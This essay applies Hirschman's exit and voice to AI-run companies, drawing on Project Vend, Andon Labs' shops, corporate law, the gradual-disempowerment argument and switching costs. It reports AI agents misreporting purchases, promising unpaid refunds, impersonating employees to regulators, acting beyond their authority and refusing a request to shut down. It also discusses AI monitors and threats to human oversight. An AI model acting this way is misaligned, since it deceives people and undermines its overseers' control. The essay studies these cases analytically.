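# Exit and voice as ways of steering powerful AI-run companies

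## What exit and voice mean

People who dislike what a company does can leave it or try to change it. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert O. Hirschman called leaving "exit" and trying to change things "voice", and social scientists have used the two words ever since. Exit from a company means no longer buying from it, quitting a job there, or selling its shares. Voice means anything someone does to change the company's conduct without ending the relationship, including complaints, votes, negotiations, appointments and vetoes.

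The terms "exit" and "voice" predate AI-run companies, in which AI systems make most of the operating or strategic decisions. Hirschman wrote about railways, schools, car makers and governments, all run by people. His scheme is still a good place to start because it breaks the influence of dissatisfied people into steps, and one can ask whether each step would still work if software made the decisions.

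### The railway and the lorries

The book grew out of a puzzle about Hirschman's work in Nigeria, where he had gone in the 1960s to study World Bank projects. In *Listen Closely*, the historian Jeremy Adelman describes field notes full of complaints from farmers about freight rates and from merchants about tax collectors. Hirschman's published analysis was still hopeful. Civil war broke out soon afterwards, and he went to a fellowship at Stanford wondering how he had ignored his own evidence.

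The puzzle concerned groundnuts (peanuts), which farmers grew in the north, some 800 miles from the ports. The state railway should have had an easy advantage over the road in carrying such a bulky crop so far, but lorries took much of the trade. On the usual economic view, losing customers to a rival should have pushed the railway's managers to improve the service, yet it stayed poor for years.

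Hirschman argued that the lost freight revenue did the managers little harm because they could count on the national treasury to cover their losses. A public outcry from shippers who had no other way to move their crop could have harmed them. But because lorries competed with the railway, the shippers with most reason to complain sent their groundnuts by road and stopped caring about the trains, so the pressure for a politically difficult reform never built up.

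This is Hirschman's interpretation of a single case, and he had no Nigerian railway without competition from lorries to compare it with. The case does show that competition can fail to bring improvement, and he spent much of the book working out when that happens.

### What exit needs in order to work

Economists had mostly assumed that exit works. In *Taking Voice Seriously*, the political scientist Leonard Schoppa recalls the passage Hirschman most liked to criticise, in which Milton Friedman proposed school vouchers so that parents could express their views "directly" by moving their children to another school. Hirschman replied that a person with less training in economics might think the direct way to express a view is to express it.

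The point behind the joke is that managers learn from exit that something is wrong, but not what. Hirschman developed this in a follow-up essay with the same main title as the book, *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1980, first published in 1974), where he contrasted the detail that voice provides with the "bareness and blankness of silent exit". His example was day care for small children. Parents find its quality hard to judge, and providers do not really know what good day care consists of either. A parent who explains what went wrong teaches the provider something that a parent who quietly removes a child does not.

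Sometimes customers leave and the supplier gets no warning that anything is wrong. If several suppliers are equally bad and disappointed customers switch among them, each supplier gains customers about as fast as it loses them, so its sales look healthy. Hirschman called this "competition as collusive behaviour" because the suppliers do as well as if they had agreed not to improve.

Exit also has to come in the right amount. If only a few customers leave, managers can ignore the loss. If nearly all of them leave at once, the company collapses before anyone can repair it. Hirschman concluded that a company recovers best when it has a mixture of alert customers, whose departure warns its managers, and inert ones, who keep paying during the repair. Let *f* be the fraction of revenue the company loses, *a* the smallest loss that moves its managers to act, and *b* the largest loss it can survive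 while they act. Exit leads to repair only when *a* < *f* < *b*. Because the treasury stood behind the railway, no loss of groundnut traffic was going to reach *a*. A company with a very rich backer may be in a similar position. If *a* is larger than *b*, no amount of exit helps, because the company goes under before its managers respond.

Hirschman called the worst case a "lazy monopoly". Its managers are comfortable with mediocre service and face just enough competition to draw off the customers who would otherwise make trouble for them, so they may welcome the departures. Most people worry instead about monopolists that overcharge. Lowenstein (2025), in a newspaper essay on Hirschman's book, retells his example of public schools in decline. Affluent families switch to private schools, and the parents who remain attend board meetings and write letters. Their complaints have less effect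 because the schools do not depend on profit and so respond less to pressure, and because the most influential families have left. Rulers have also deliberately used exit to weaken opposition. Hirschman read Fidel Castro's willingness to let opponents emigrate from Cuba as a way to keep dissent down without building an all-powerful secret police.

Hirschman accepted the awkward conclusion that in some markets a little competition is worse than none. Schoppa places the problem between open competition and full monopoly. In an open market, managers can watch sales and react to any drop. In a full monopoly, customers can't leave, so they complain, and managers have reason to set up channels for hearing them. Three car makers that all build unsafe cars face too little pressure from either lost sales or complaints. A market with a handful of large companies building advanced AI models looks more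 like the three car makers than like either extreme, though this is a guess based on the market's structure.

The information problem might be smaller in an AI-run company. An AI system that reads every support message and usage record of the customers who left could probably work out why they went, which Nigerian railway officials had no means of doing. The lazy monopoly is harder to get rid of, because ignorance did not cause it. The railway's managers knew about the competition from lorries but had no reason to mind it, and better data would not have given them one. Whether an AI-run company had the same problem would depend on which losses its AI systems act to avoid and who set them up that way.

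### Voice and loyalty

Hirschman defined voice broadly, as any attempt "to change, rather than to escape from, an objectionable state of affairs". This includes everything from a mild complaint to a shop assistant to a riot, as well as appeals over the managers' heads. While writing the book, he corresponded with the consumer activist Ralph Nader, who, as Adelman recounts, used testimony from lawsuits over the Chevrolet Corvair to mount a public campaign against the car and its maker. The campaign contributed to a federal vehicle safety law in 1966, which drivers would have been unlikely to get just by buying Fords instead.

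Some later writers define voice more narrowly. Scott Gehlbach, in *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice*, treats it as the capacity of an organisation's members to take part in setting its policy. The difference matters for powerful companies because managers are free to ignore the information in a complaint, while a vote or a veto can bind them. In this report, voice covers both, and "formal say" means the binding kind.

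Voice usually takes more time and effort than exit, and perhaps more money. If the company does change, everyone who shares the grievance benefits whether or not they helped, so many people keep quiet and hope somebody else will act. Hirschman thought he had underrated one exception. Where a public interest is at stake, some people find taking part rewarding, as the next best thing to having the policy they want. He argued that customers will switch to another food product if the taste declines, but will protest if it becomes a health hazard.

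He saw the same split among shareholders. They had long followed the "Wall Street rule", under which investors who dislike the management sell the stock. Around 1970, citizens' groups began to press large American universities over pollution and racial discrimination at companies in which the universities held shares, notably General Motors. The universities mostly kept their shares and tried to influence the companies. This evidence comes from a few institutions over a few years, all dealing with ordinary companies. It shows which response the investors chose, but not what the companies then did.

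Loyalty, the third term in the book's title, means an attachment to an organisation that leads people to stay and speak up when they could leave. People can also stay without being loyal. A customer whose only supplier is bad is captive, however she feels about it, and a firm that has spent months teaching a specialised supplier its requirements will hesitate, out of self-interest, to switch. Hirschman conceded in the later essay that he had given too little weight to the costs of switching.

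Adelman calls loyalty the weakest of the three concepts, more a default than a choice. The political theorist Brian Barry, whose 1974 review Schoppa summarises, complained that Hirschman could use loyalty to account for almost any outcome. That seems fair, because if people who stay are loyal by definition, loyalty does not explain why they stayed. The concept is still useful for describing a motive if there is evidence of that motive besides the fact that people stayed.

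Barry also objected that Hirschman often wrote as if people chose between exit and voice, when in fact they make two decisions, whether to leave and whether to speak. They can do both, as when an engineer resigns and publishes her reasons, or neither, as when a colleague stays for twenty years and never says a word. Exit and voice can each strengthen or weaken the other.

### Customers, employees and shareholders

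Lowenstein applies the terms to an unhappy employee, who can complain to the boss (voice) or quit (exit), and to the boss, who must decide how far to placate employees and customers to keep them. For a company as a whole, the distinction looks like this for the three groups that deal with it most directly.

| Group | What they withdraw by leaving | Formal say in a typical US company |
|---|---|---|
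| Customers | Their payments, and often data about how they use the product | None, beyond their rights under contracts and consumer law |
| Employees | Their labour, skill and knowledge of the business | None as employees, unless a union contract provides some; a number of other countries reserve board seats for them |
| Shareholders | Their own stake, which passes to whoever buys the shares | Votes to elect directors and to approve some major transactions |

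Only shareholders have a regular vote, and their exit takes the least from the company. When a customer leaves, the company loses revenue, and when an employee leaves, work goes undone until someone else learns to do it. When a shareholder sells on a stock exchange, another investor pays for the shares and the company's cash doesn't change. Economists have long disputed whether a lower share price disciplines managers anyway. People who don't buy from the company, work for it or own any of it are not in the table. If its conduct harms them, they have nothing to withdraw and no vote, so they must rely on the law, public protest, or a customer, employee or shareholder acting for them.

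### Who decides inside a company

A shareholder's vote affects a company's conduct indirectly, and understanding how takes only a little company law. Delaware law is the natural example because about two-thirds of publicly traded US companies are incorporated in that state, according to *The Delaware General Corporation Law*, part of an online textbook from Open Casebook.

Under section 141(a) of the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, a board of directors manages the company's business or directs those who do. Shareholders elect the directors, who appoint the chief executive and other senior managers. Shareholders have no right to manage daily operations themselves, according to Open Casebook. If most shareholders want the company to withdraw a dangerous product, they can ask the board to do it. If the board refuses, they can elect other directors, who can then tell the managers to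 withdraw the product or appoint managers who will. The attempt can fail at any of these steps.

Directors have wide discretion. They owe the company and its shareholders duties of care and loyalty, where "loyalty" has the legal meaning of not putting their own interests first, not Hirschman's meaning. *The Delaware Way*, the state's own guide, explains that within those duties the board generally makes business decisions, although some major transactions also need the shareholders' consent. A company's founding charter can change this arrangement, and so can a contract. Section 122(18) of the Delaware Code lets a company make agreements with particular shareholders despite the board's general authority, including promises not to take certain actions without their approval. A shareholder with such an agreement may have more influence over a given decision than the size of its stake would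 suggest.

A share usually combines economic rights (a claim on the company's profits) with voting rights (a say in its decisions). By default each share carries one vote, but a company can separate the two kinds of rights by issuing different classes of shares. Suppose a company's founders hold 20 of its 100 shares, with ten votes each, and outside investors hold the other 80, with one vote each. The founders then have 200 of the 280 votes, or 71%, but a claim on only 20% of the profits. In general, holders of a fraction *s* of the shares, with *k* votes per share against everyone else's one, have *ks* / (*ks* + 1 − *s*) of the votes. They have a majority once *s* exceeds 1 / (*k* + 1), which at ten votes a share is just over 9%. Even if all the outside investors voted to drop the dangerous product, the founders could outvote them. A government can also hold a single share that earns almost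 nothing but carries a veto.

Any of these people can therefore act on their dislike of a company without changing its conduct. The groundnut shippers stopped using the railway, but the trains ran as badly as before. An investor who sells in disgust changes who owns the shares, but not necessarily how the company behaves. The question is whether an action changes what the company does or only who deals with it and who owns it. This applies to customers who switch, employees who quit, shareholders who sell or vote, and anyone with the power to appoint a director or block a decision.

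## What it means for AI to run a company

How well exit and voice work depends partly on who makes the company's decisions. AI can take over more or less of that job, and it helps to distinguish three levels.

| Grade | What the AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory | Forecasts, drafts and recommends | Managers make the decisions |
| Operational | Sets prices, orders stock, schedules staff | Managers choose the business and its aims, and can overrule the AI |
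| Strategic | Also decides what business to be in and where to invest | Hold shares, board seats or legal title, but manage nothing |

An AI-run company can belong to the operational or the strategic grade. Fagan (2026) reports in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* that International Holding Company, a large business group in the United Arab Emirates, has experimented with an AI system that observes its board. Observing is advisory at most, so the company belongs to neither grade. The real businesses that come closest to being AI-run are very small.

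### A shop in an office

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) is an unusually frank account of an AI running a business. The AI developer worked with Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own), to put a version of its model Claude in charge of a shop in its San Francisco office.

The shop was a small fridge, some baskets and a tablet for self-checkout. In the first phase, in early 2025, the AI manager, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and answered customers over the office chat system, while people from Andon Labs filled the shelves. The shop lost money. Anthropic reported that Claudius passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online, sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and for a time told customers to pay into an account that did not exist.

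Customers had plenty of voice in this shop, since Claudius gave discounts to people who asked for them, but persuading it did not always lead to lasting change. One employee asked why it offered a 25% staff discount when staff made up 99% of its customers. Claudius agreed it was an excellent point, announced that it would abolish discount codes, and was offering them again within days. Anthropic counted learning and memory among the system's main weaknesses.

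For the second phase, which ran until late 2025, Anthropic used newer models, gave Claudius software for tracking customers and costs, and added machines in San Francisco, New York and London. Weeks with a loss largely disappeared. Anthropic also installed a second AI agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive, to set sales targets and stop the giveaways. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Seymour approved about eight requests for lenient treatment of customers for every one it refused. It also tripled the number of refunds. Anthropic suspected that the shop made money in spite of its chief executive, which ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and had many of the same blind spots. Anthropic also made Claudius check costs and delivery times before quoting a price, which helped more than the chief executive did.

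People still had to stop the worst decisions. The two agents were ready to agree a fixed price for a large quantity of onions the following January, until an employee told them about a 1958 American law against onion futures. Claudius offered someone a job as a security guard at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage, until a colleague pointed out that it had no authority to employ anyone. After a muddled vote on the chief executive's name, Claudius announced that a member of staff had been elected chief executive, and the project's overseers had to take back control. From the start of the second phase, they had also kept Claudius from making payments, so every purchase had to go through a human.

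Only the overseers used authority to correct Claudius. The employees who stopped the onion contract and the security job did so by sending a persuasive message, and people with worse motives could do the same. Anthropic lent the system to reporters at the *Wall Street Journal*, who talked it into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). A manager that gives way to any good argument is easy to influence, but it does not distinguish between people with a fair complaint and people who want free goods.

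It is hard to say how good AI has since become at running vending machines. Andon Labs stated in its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) that none of its agents had made a meaningful profit, even though its staff regularly stepped in. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* that by June 2026 Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson doubted that humans could do much better. Petersson has an interest in the answer, but the second phase of Project Vend does show improvement.

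### Shops with leases and staff

In 2026 Andon Labs moved on to businesses with human employees. It leased a shop in San Francisco for three years and left an AI agent called Luna to set up a profitable store there, with a $100,000 budget, a company credit card and internet access. According to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026), Luna runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and it designed the brand, chose the stock, set the prices and opening hours, and hired the staff. SFist (2026) reported that Luna failed to schedule any of them for opening day. According to a local reporter quoted by Slashdot, $60,000 of the budget remained by September, and sales were far below the cost of running the AI.

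The second business is a café in Stockholm run by Mona, an agent built on Google's Gemini model. Andon Labs told Euronews (2026) that Mona secured permits, designed the menu, found suppliers and recruited baristas. Mona started in mid-April with $21,000. According to Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, about a month later it had spent more than $16,000, partly on setup, and taken $5,700 in sales. It bought 3,000 rubber gloves and, according to an Andon Labs post quoted by Willison (2026), 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit*, reported that in November the café was still making fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many days running the AI cost at least as much as the café took in.

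An ordinary café with so few customers would have to change or close. Andon Labs keeps its businesses open as experiments, and SFist reported that its founders never expected the San Francisco shop to make much money. Like Hirschman's Nigerian railway, both shops have a backer that covers their losses. They can't show whether an AI manager would improve when customers stay away, because losing customers has had few consequences so far.

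The AI-run businesses in Stockholm and San Francisco are more informative about voice than about exit. In Stockholm, baristas put the odder purchases of Mona, their AI manager, on a shelf that customers could see and called it the "Hall of Shame". In San Francisco, a clerk called Luna, the AI running his shop, a "decent manager", but he sometimes ignored its instructions to check the stockroom because he didn't want to leave the shop floor unattended. Luna also kept asking him to remove an electrical cover that it had mistaken for a loose coaster. Staff can work around an AI manager's instructions in these businesses because it depends on them for everything physical.

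The first dismissal, in August 2026, shows most clearly who was in charge. One worker in San Francisco had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it, so it issued warnings and arranged training but went no further. Andon Labs told it to look up its policy and consider whether the worker still suited the job. Luna recommended dismissal, and people at Andon Labs, which legally employs the staff, reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. At least this decision involved human decision-makers, contrary to Petersson's claim, which Lichtenberg had reported two months earlier, that AI agents were running real businesses without any.

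Both shops therefore belong in the operational grade, even though the agents made some choices that a founder would normally make, such as what to sell. Andon Labs picked the city, the premises, the budget and the goal, and could step in at any time. But in a statement that Blooloop published, the company predicted that eventually "humans will not be able to stay in the loop". In September 2026 it began offering Pion, the software behind its businesses, to other people through a waiting list. If some of them depend on their companies for a living, those companies will be a better test of exit than a subsidised café.

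### Whether the law requires people

American law does not treat software as a person, so software cannot hold property or employ anyone in its own name. Luna therefore legally owns nothing, although it described itself to Sherwood News as the owner of Andon Market. A company can hold property and employ people, which raises the question of whether software could control a company that has no people in it.

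An ordinary Delaware corporation can't make an AI system a director, because section 141(b) of the state's corporation law requires every director to be a natural person (a human being). The directors could follow an AI system's advice on everything, but they would keep the legal power to stop doing so, and they would still have duties of care and loyalty.

The limited liability company, or LLC, is more flexible. Its owners, called members, set most of its rules in a private contract called the operating agreement. In *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014), the law professor Shawn Bayern described how this freedom could be used to create a company without people. A person founds an LLC as its only member and adopts an operating agreement that commits the company to do whatever a certain program determines. The founder then withdraws. The LLC still exists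 and can own property and make contracts, but only the program controls what it does.

A widely used model statute dissolves an LLC after 90 days without members, but Bayern argued that the operating agreement could override this rule. Another law professor, Lynn LoPucki, accepted this argument in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) and found the result alarming. He argued that software could lawfully control most kinds of company in most countries, that governments often don't know who controls the companies they register, and that a company facing a strict law can move its registration elsewhere. He expected software-controlled companies to do best in crime, because there would be no human to arrest.

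The lawyer Matthew Scherer argued in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018) that courts should not read the statutes this way, because legislatures wrote them for businesses with human owners. A judge seems more likely to agree with Scherer than to accept a company designed to have no people in it. Banks also usually want to know which people control an account. These obstacles make an ownerless company precarious but not impossible, particularly if it can operate on digital currency and nobody has a reason to sue.

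Fagan asks what should happen once an AI business has lost its owner. His example is a newsletter that automatically gathers articles, sends them to subscribers and collects their payments. If the record of who owns it disappeared, the newsletter could keep running. Nobody would pay tax on its income, so it could undercut newsletters whose owners pay tax.

Fagan would use old rules of property law to assign an owner to an AI-run business that has none. If someone can trace the software to its creator, or to a server that one person or firm uses exclusively, that party would own it, much as the owner of a thing usually owns what grows from it (the doctrine of accession). If the code runs untraceably on a large cloud provider's machines, it would belong to whoever first gains access and takes custody, as with abandoned goods. If taking custody costs more than the business is worth, governments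 or charities could pay a bounty. These rules would give the tax office someone to bill and dissatisfied customers someone to sue. They would do little to select an owner who listens, since untraceable businesses would go to whoever took custody first.

For now, the ownerless company is mostly a thought experiment. Fagan himself writes that every corporation still relies on managers' discretion, because businesses face too much that can't be foreseen. A more pressing possibility is a correctly registered company whose owners and directors no longer have much influence over what it does.

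### Why companies might stop serving people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that this could happen to whole economies without any AI system rebelling or seizing power. The argument has six steps when applied to companies.

1. Companies and markets currently give people a good deal of what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People keep it that way partly through deliberate acts, such as boycotts, strikes and choosing where to work. More important is that companies need human workers, and customers with money to spend. Consumer spending is about 70% of US economic output, and pay for labour has stayed at around 60% for over a century.
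3. AI could replace people in nearly all mental work, whereas earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to move to others. Wages would shrink, and unless governments redistributed income, so would people's spending.
4. Competition would push companies along this path, because one that kept strict human oversight would lose to rivals that let AI systems decide.
5. Companies that needed people less would have less reason to serve them, and the deliberate acts would lose their force too. Where harmful conduct already pays, AI systems might pursue it more effectively.
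6. The same companies would use their wealth to influence governments and culture, which people might otherwise use to restore the balance.

At the mild end, people stay comfortable but lose their say in what the economy produces. At the severe end, they can no longer afford land, energy and other necessities because AI systems outbid them.

The second step matters most for exit and voice. The deliberate acts that Kulveit and colleagues describe are largely forms of exit and voice, and they work because the company needs what the dissatisfied person can withhold. A strike is a threat only if the employer can't easily replace the strikers, so employees would probably lose their leverage first. The figures for spending and wages show that the US economy as a whole depends on people, but they are weaker evidence about any one company, which may sell mainly to other businesses and employ hardly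 anyone.

The fourth step looks weaker on present evidence. In Project Vend, required checks made the shop more profitable and human intervention kept it out of an illegal contract, so a rival without them would have done worse. Kulveit and colleagues have much more capable systems in mind, and with those, oversight may well become a disadvantage. That would presumably happen earlier in some trades than in others, though, and customers, insurers or regulators could make oversight worth paying for.

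One serious objection is that people would still own the companies. If wages fell to nothing but people kept every share, they would receive and spend the profits, and companies would still compete for human customers. The owners could also still dismiss the directors. Kulveit and colleagues accept that share ownership or redistribution might keep people well off, but they expect AI systems to control a growing share of resources and decisions anyway. It isn't obvious why this would happen if the law keeps enforcing owners' claims. The argument holds only if owners stop using their rights, perhaps because they can no longer judge what the company is doing, or if the law weakens, as in the sixth step.

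The objection also applies only to people who own shares. A person who lived on wages and holds no shares loses her income, and with it her leverage as a worker and most of her leverage as a customer. If a small minority held most of the shares, companies could keep serving their owners and still neglect nearly everyone else.

A second objection, from Kulveit and colleagues, is that AI labour will be too fast, too extensive and too complex for people to supervise closely. But one AI system could review another's decisions and pass the few doubtful ones to a human. The closest thing to a test here is Seymour Cash, the AI chief executive that was meant to prevent leniency but approved most of it. Its failure is weak evidence against AI supervision in general, because supervisor and subordinate ran on the same model and the supervisor also had sales targets to meet. A monitor that ran on a different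 model and only looked for problems might do considerably better. It is less clear that people could tell whether it was doing better, because they would be relying on its reports.

### What changes when the manager is an AI

Some of these difficulties also arise in ordinary companies, where managers know more than shareholders do and sometimes mislead them. But four differences could make an AI-run company harder, or occasionally easier, to steer.

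The first two are speed and volume. Shareholders typically vote once a year and boards meet every few weeks or months, which suits a company whose managers make important decisions slowly. The trials don't test how this schedule would cope with much faster decisions. In *On Running a Real Business*, Luna said it made dozens of decisions a day, which a busy human shopkeeper could match. But a large company could run many copies of its software day and night, and so act on a bad policy many thousands of times before anybody with a vote heard about it. The copies might also fail together, because, as Anthropic warned, agents based on similar models could go wrong for similar reasons. In an ordinary company, one branch manager's mistake often stays in one branch.

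People outside the management also depend on reports. In an AI-run company, an AI system may write most of them, and early examples give reason to doubt them. An agent that Andon Labs set up to buy supplies for a *Fortune* conference recorded that it had bought items when it hadn't, then ordered everything the night before. Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* describes an agent in a simulated vending business that promised customers refunds it never paid. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that Mona impersonated two employees in emails to city regulators. Luna described itself as independent, but a local reporter found that people still had to rubber-stamp its decisions. Shareholders in such a company would want evidence from sources other than the AI manager, such as bank statements, stock counts and conversations with the staff.

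The last difference is that nobody knows which rewards and threats an AI manager responds to. Companies give human executives shares so that they lose money when the price falls, and boards can sack them. Luna has no salary, shares or career. It was told to make a profit and has failed to, but its approach hasn't visibly changed. During the *Fortune* trial, a member of the magazine's staff asked the purchasing agent to shut itself down and hand control to a human, and it refused. The agent also refused an order backed by a forged letter, so it may have treated both as requests from people without the authority to make them. That explanation is at least as likely as a self-preservation instinct, which Petersson jokingly suggested.

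On the other hand, the people who control an AI manager don't have to motivate it. They can rewrite its instructions or replace the model, as Anthropic did between the phases of Project Vend, which no board can do to a human chief executive. But the shareholders, and even the directors, may not have this power. At Andon Market, Andon Labs decides Luna's instructions, and Anthropic, which makes the model, decides how the next version of Claude will behave.

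## Customers leaving, switching costs and network effects

Customers can't rewrite an AI manager's instructions, and they have no vote in the company. They can take their money elsewhere, but their leaving changes the company's conduct only if five conditions hold:

1. Customers notice the conduct and mind it.
2. A rival offers something they like better.
3. Moving to the rival is worth the trouble.
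4. The company misses the revenue.
5. Whoever makes the company's decisions connects the loss with the conduct.

The fourth condition failed at the Nigerian railway because the treasury covered the railway's losses. The others can fail too. Almost all the evidence on whether they hold in AI comes from AI developers, which people still run.

### What moving costs

A switching cost is what a customer loses in money, time, data or habit by moving to a rival. Suppose a customer's switching cost is 60, and she expects to need the service for another 12 months. A rival that is better by 3 a month would gain her only 36 over the year, so she stays. She breaks even when the rival is better by 60 / 12 = 5 a month, so her present supplier can offer up to that much less value without losing her. In general, a supplier can fall short of a rival by up to *c* / *T* a month, where *c* is the switching cost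 and *T* is the number of months the customer expects to need the service.

Switching costs give a company some freedom to do things its customers dislike, not only to raise prices. Suppose switching would cost a customer the equivalent of 5 a month, and she would pay 4 a month to avoid supporting a company that sells to the military. She will disapprove of the sale but remain a customer, as she would with anything she would pay less than 5 a month to avoid.

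A shorter horizon increases the freedom. With only 3 months left, the same customer would put up with a shortfall of 20 a month. The horizon also shrinks if she doubts that the rival will stay better for long. That doubt is reasonable with AI models, since developers often overtake one another.

Companies know that customers find it harder to leave over time, so they compete for them early. Farrell and Klemperer (2006) call the typical result "bargain-then-ripoff" pricing in *Coordination and Lock-In*, their survey of the theory. The price is low to attract customers and high once leaving is expensive. In the simplest models customers lose nothing overall, because a supplier that expects to take an extra 60 from a customer later will give her about 60 off at the start if competition is strong enough.

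Farrell and Klemperer think things usually work out worse than this. Companies may spend the money on marketing instead of discounts, and the distorted prices mislead customers about when to switch. On balance, they expect switching costs to raise prices. Harmful externalities, which fall on people outside the company's dealings, are a further problem. An early discount might repay a customer for a later overcharge, but it does nothing for someone a government spies on with the help of the company's product.

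It also matters whether a company can treat customers differently. If it has to charge everyone the same price, it must compromise between exploiting its existing customers and attracting new ones. A company with many captive customers will lean towards exploiting them, which leaves new customers to its smaller rivals. Customers who might leave also protect those who wouldn't, because everyone gets the lower price needed to keep them.

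An AI system that sets prices could weaken that protection. It could estimate *c* and *T* for each customer from their history and offer a better deal only to those about to leave. Nobody has shown an AI-run company doing this, but it would require only the operational grade of AI control. Ordinary companies already offer discounts to customers who call to cancel.

### Waiting for everyone else

Some products become more valuable to each user as more people use them. This network effect can keep people with a company that they would all like to leave, because each benefits from the others staying.

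Suppose ten colleagues use the same messaging service, and each gets 1 unit of value from every colleague they can reach on it. A rival service works the same way but is worth 3 units more to each of them, because they prefer its design or the conduct of the company that runs it. With all ten on the old service, each gets 9 units. If all ten moved, each would get 12, but someone who moved alone would get only 3.

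| Colleagues already on the rival | Value of staying | Value of moving |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 3 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 5 | 7 |
| 9 | 0 | 12 |

If four of the ten customers switched, each of the others would do better by following, and the whole group would soon switch. Economists call this tipping. But the first four would be worse off until the rest arrived, so nobody wants to go first. The old company keeps all ten customers, and its sales figures look the same as if they were content.

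Expectations can break the deadlock or maintain it. As Farrell and Klemperer point out, a network that people expect to succeed will tend to succeed for that reason. A boycott campaign that publishes a running count of pledges is partly trying to create such an expectation, although anyone who models boycotts formally also has to explain why people make the sacrifice of joining. The deadlock mostly disappears if people can use both services at once, which economists call multihoming. A colleague can then install the rival immediately and delete the old service once enough of the others have switched.

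Chatbots don't seem to have strong direct network effects, because a person gets much the same answer whether or not her friends use the same one. Indirect effects are more plausible. If software firms connect their products to the most popular assistant first, its popularity makes it more useful. An AI-run company in another trade would have whatever network effects that trade has, so an AI system running a social network or a large marketplace could neglect its users for longer than one running a café could.

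### How firmly AI services hold their customers

A person who has used one chatbot for a year may lose a good deal by leaving it. The chatbot may remember her projects and preferences, and moving saved conversations, files and workflows takes work, as Nordqvist (2026) notes in *Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear*. Connections to other products can also keep her from leaving. Early in 2026 Google began linking its Gemini chatbot to users' Gmail, photos, YouTube and searches. Lisa (2026), in *Harvard finds just 2.9% of Americans pay for AI*, suggests that this kind of integration may decide which companies keep their customers.

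So far, though, people leave easily. *Competition in Generative AI* (Egan, Russel and colleagues, 2026) studied American card payments by 174 million consumers from January 2021 to April 2026. Of the people who paid OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI for an AI service, only 20% to 45%, depending on the company, were still paying it a year later. If customers leave at a steady rate, each company loses between 6% and 13% of them every month. Switching rose around the release of major new models. Egan and colleagues also estimated, using a model of demand, that people care much more about having some AI service than about which company provides it.

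These figures don't show why people left. Some may have gone back to a free version or stopped using AI, and Nordqvist notes that others may have returned later or paid in another way. The card records also leave out people who never paid and companies that buy AI for their staff. Still, such low retention would be hard to explain if most subscribers found leaving difficult or expensive.

Nolan (2026), in *ChatGPT's market share is slipping as Google and rivals close the gap*, cites data from the app-tracking firm Apptopia showing that one in five users of AI apps has more than one. Egan and colleagues found that paying for several services was also common, but became less so as the services' capabilities increasingly overlapped. Using several services, or multihoming, makes exit easier, since a customer can try a rival before giving anything up. It also makes exit harder for the company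 to see, because someone who keeps a subscription but takes most of her questions elsewhere still counts as a customer.

Changes in market share also need careful reading, because a company can lose share in a fast-growing market while gaining customers. According to Nolan, ChatGPT's share of the app market fell from 69.1% to 45.3% in the year to January 2026, while Gemini's rose from 14.7% to 25.2% and that of Grok, xAI's chatbot, from 1.6% to 15.2%. *Three Strategic Bets on AI's Future*, a paper summarised by the University of Maryland's Smith School, used app-store data on seven assistants from May 2023 to December 2025. It found that big launches tended to coincide with growth in the whole market, and it found little sign that the leading assistants took users from one another. That fits with the card data if people add free apps readily but pay for only one or two. A company loses little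 revenue when its rivals win mostly new users.

Rules and tools for moving data could make leaving easier still. The European Union's Data Act, which began to apply in September 2025, requires cloud providers to help customers switch. Providers can demand at most two months' notice, must normally complete the move within 30 days and, from January 2027, may not charge for switching. Fixed-term contracts can still include proportionate penalties for leaving early.

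These rules mostly help businesses. Individuals have an older right under EU data protection law to take the personal data they provided to one company and give it to another. European regulators interpret this to include what a person typed and did, but not what the company inferred about her, so the right may not cover a chatbot's own conclusions about its user. Anthropic offers people moving to Claude a way around this, in which they ask their old chatbot to write out what it remembers, then paste the result into Claude. This depends on the old chatbot giving a full answer.

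Switching is more work for business customers, who have to consider security, administrative controls and staff training. A firm that has built AI agents into its daily work may also have to rebuild and retest them on another company's models. Many businesses hedge by using several suppliers at once, according to a survey of business leaders reported in Charles River Associates' *Contested Ground*.

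Business customers have few suppliers to choose from. Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had almost 90% of the market for business customers at the end of 2025. All three restrict customers from using their services to develop competing models, and Anthropic's terms extend to competing products in general. Since Anthropic also sells its own coding tools, those terms could cover a firm such as Cursor, which built its coding app largely on Claude.

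Suppliers can also end the relationship. In 2025 Anthropic cut off Windsurf, a coding start-up that OpenAI was about to buy, and later OpenAI itself. In January 2026 it blocked xAI. A customer in Cursor's position has reason to be careful about voice as well as exit, because its supplier is also a competitor that could cut it off. Brookings thinks such firms can still leave, since the leading models are about equally good and they could also use cheap Chinese models that anyone can download. That remains true only while the alternatives are nearly as good.

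### The QuitGPT boycott

Most customers who have left an AI developer did so for a better or cheaper product. In early 2026, however, a large number left, or said they would, because of what a company had done.

The immediate cause was a dispute about military contracts. The US Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, told Anthropic to let the military use its models for "all lawful purposes" or lose its contract. *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology within six months. Hours later, on 27 February, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that OpenAI would supply the Pentagon's classified network instead, under a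 contract worth up to $200 million.

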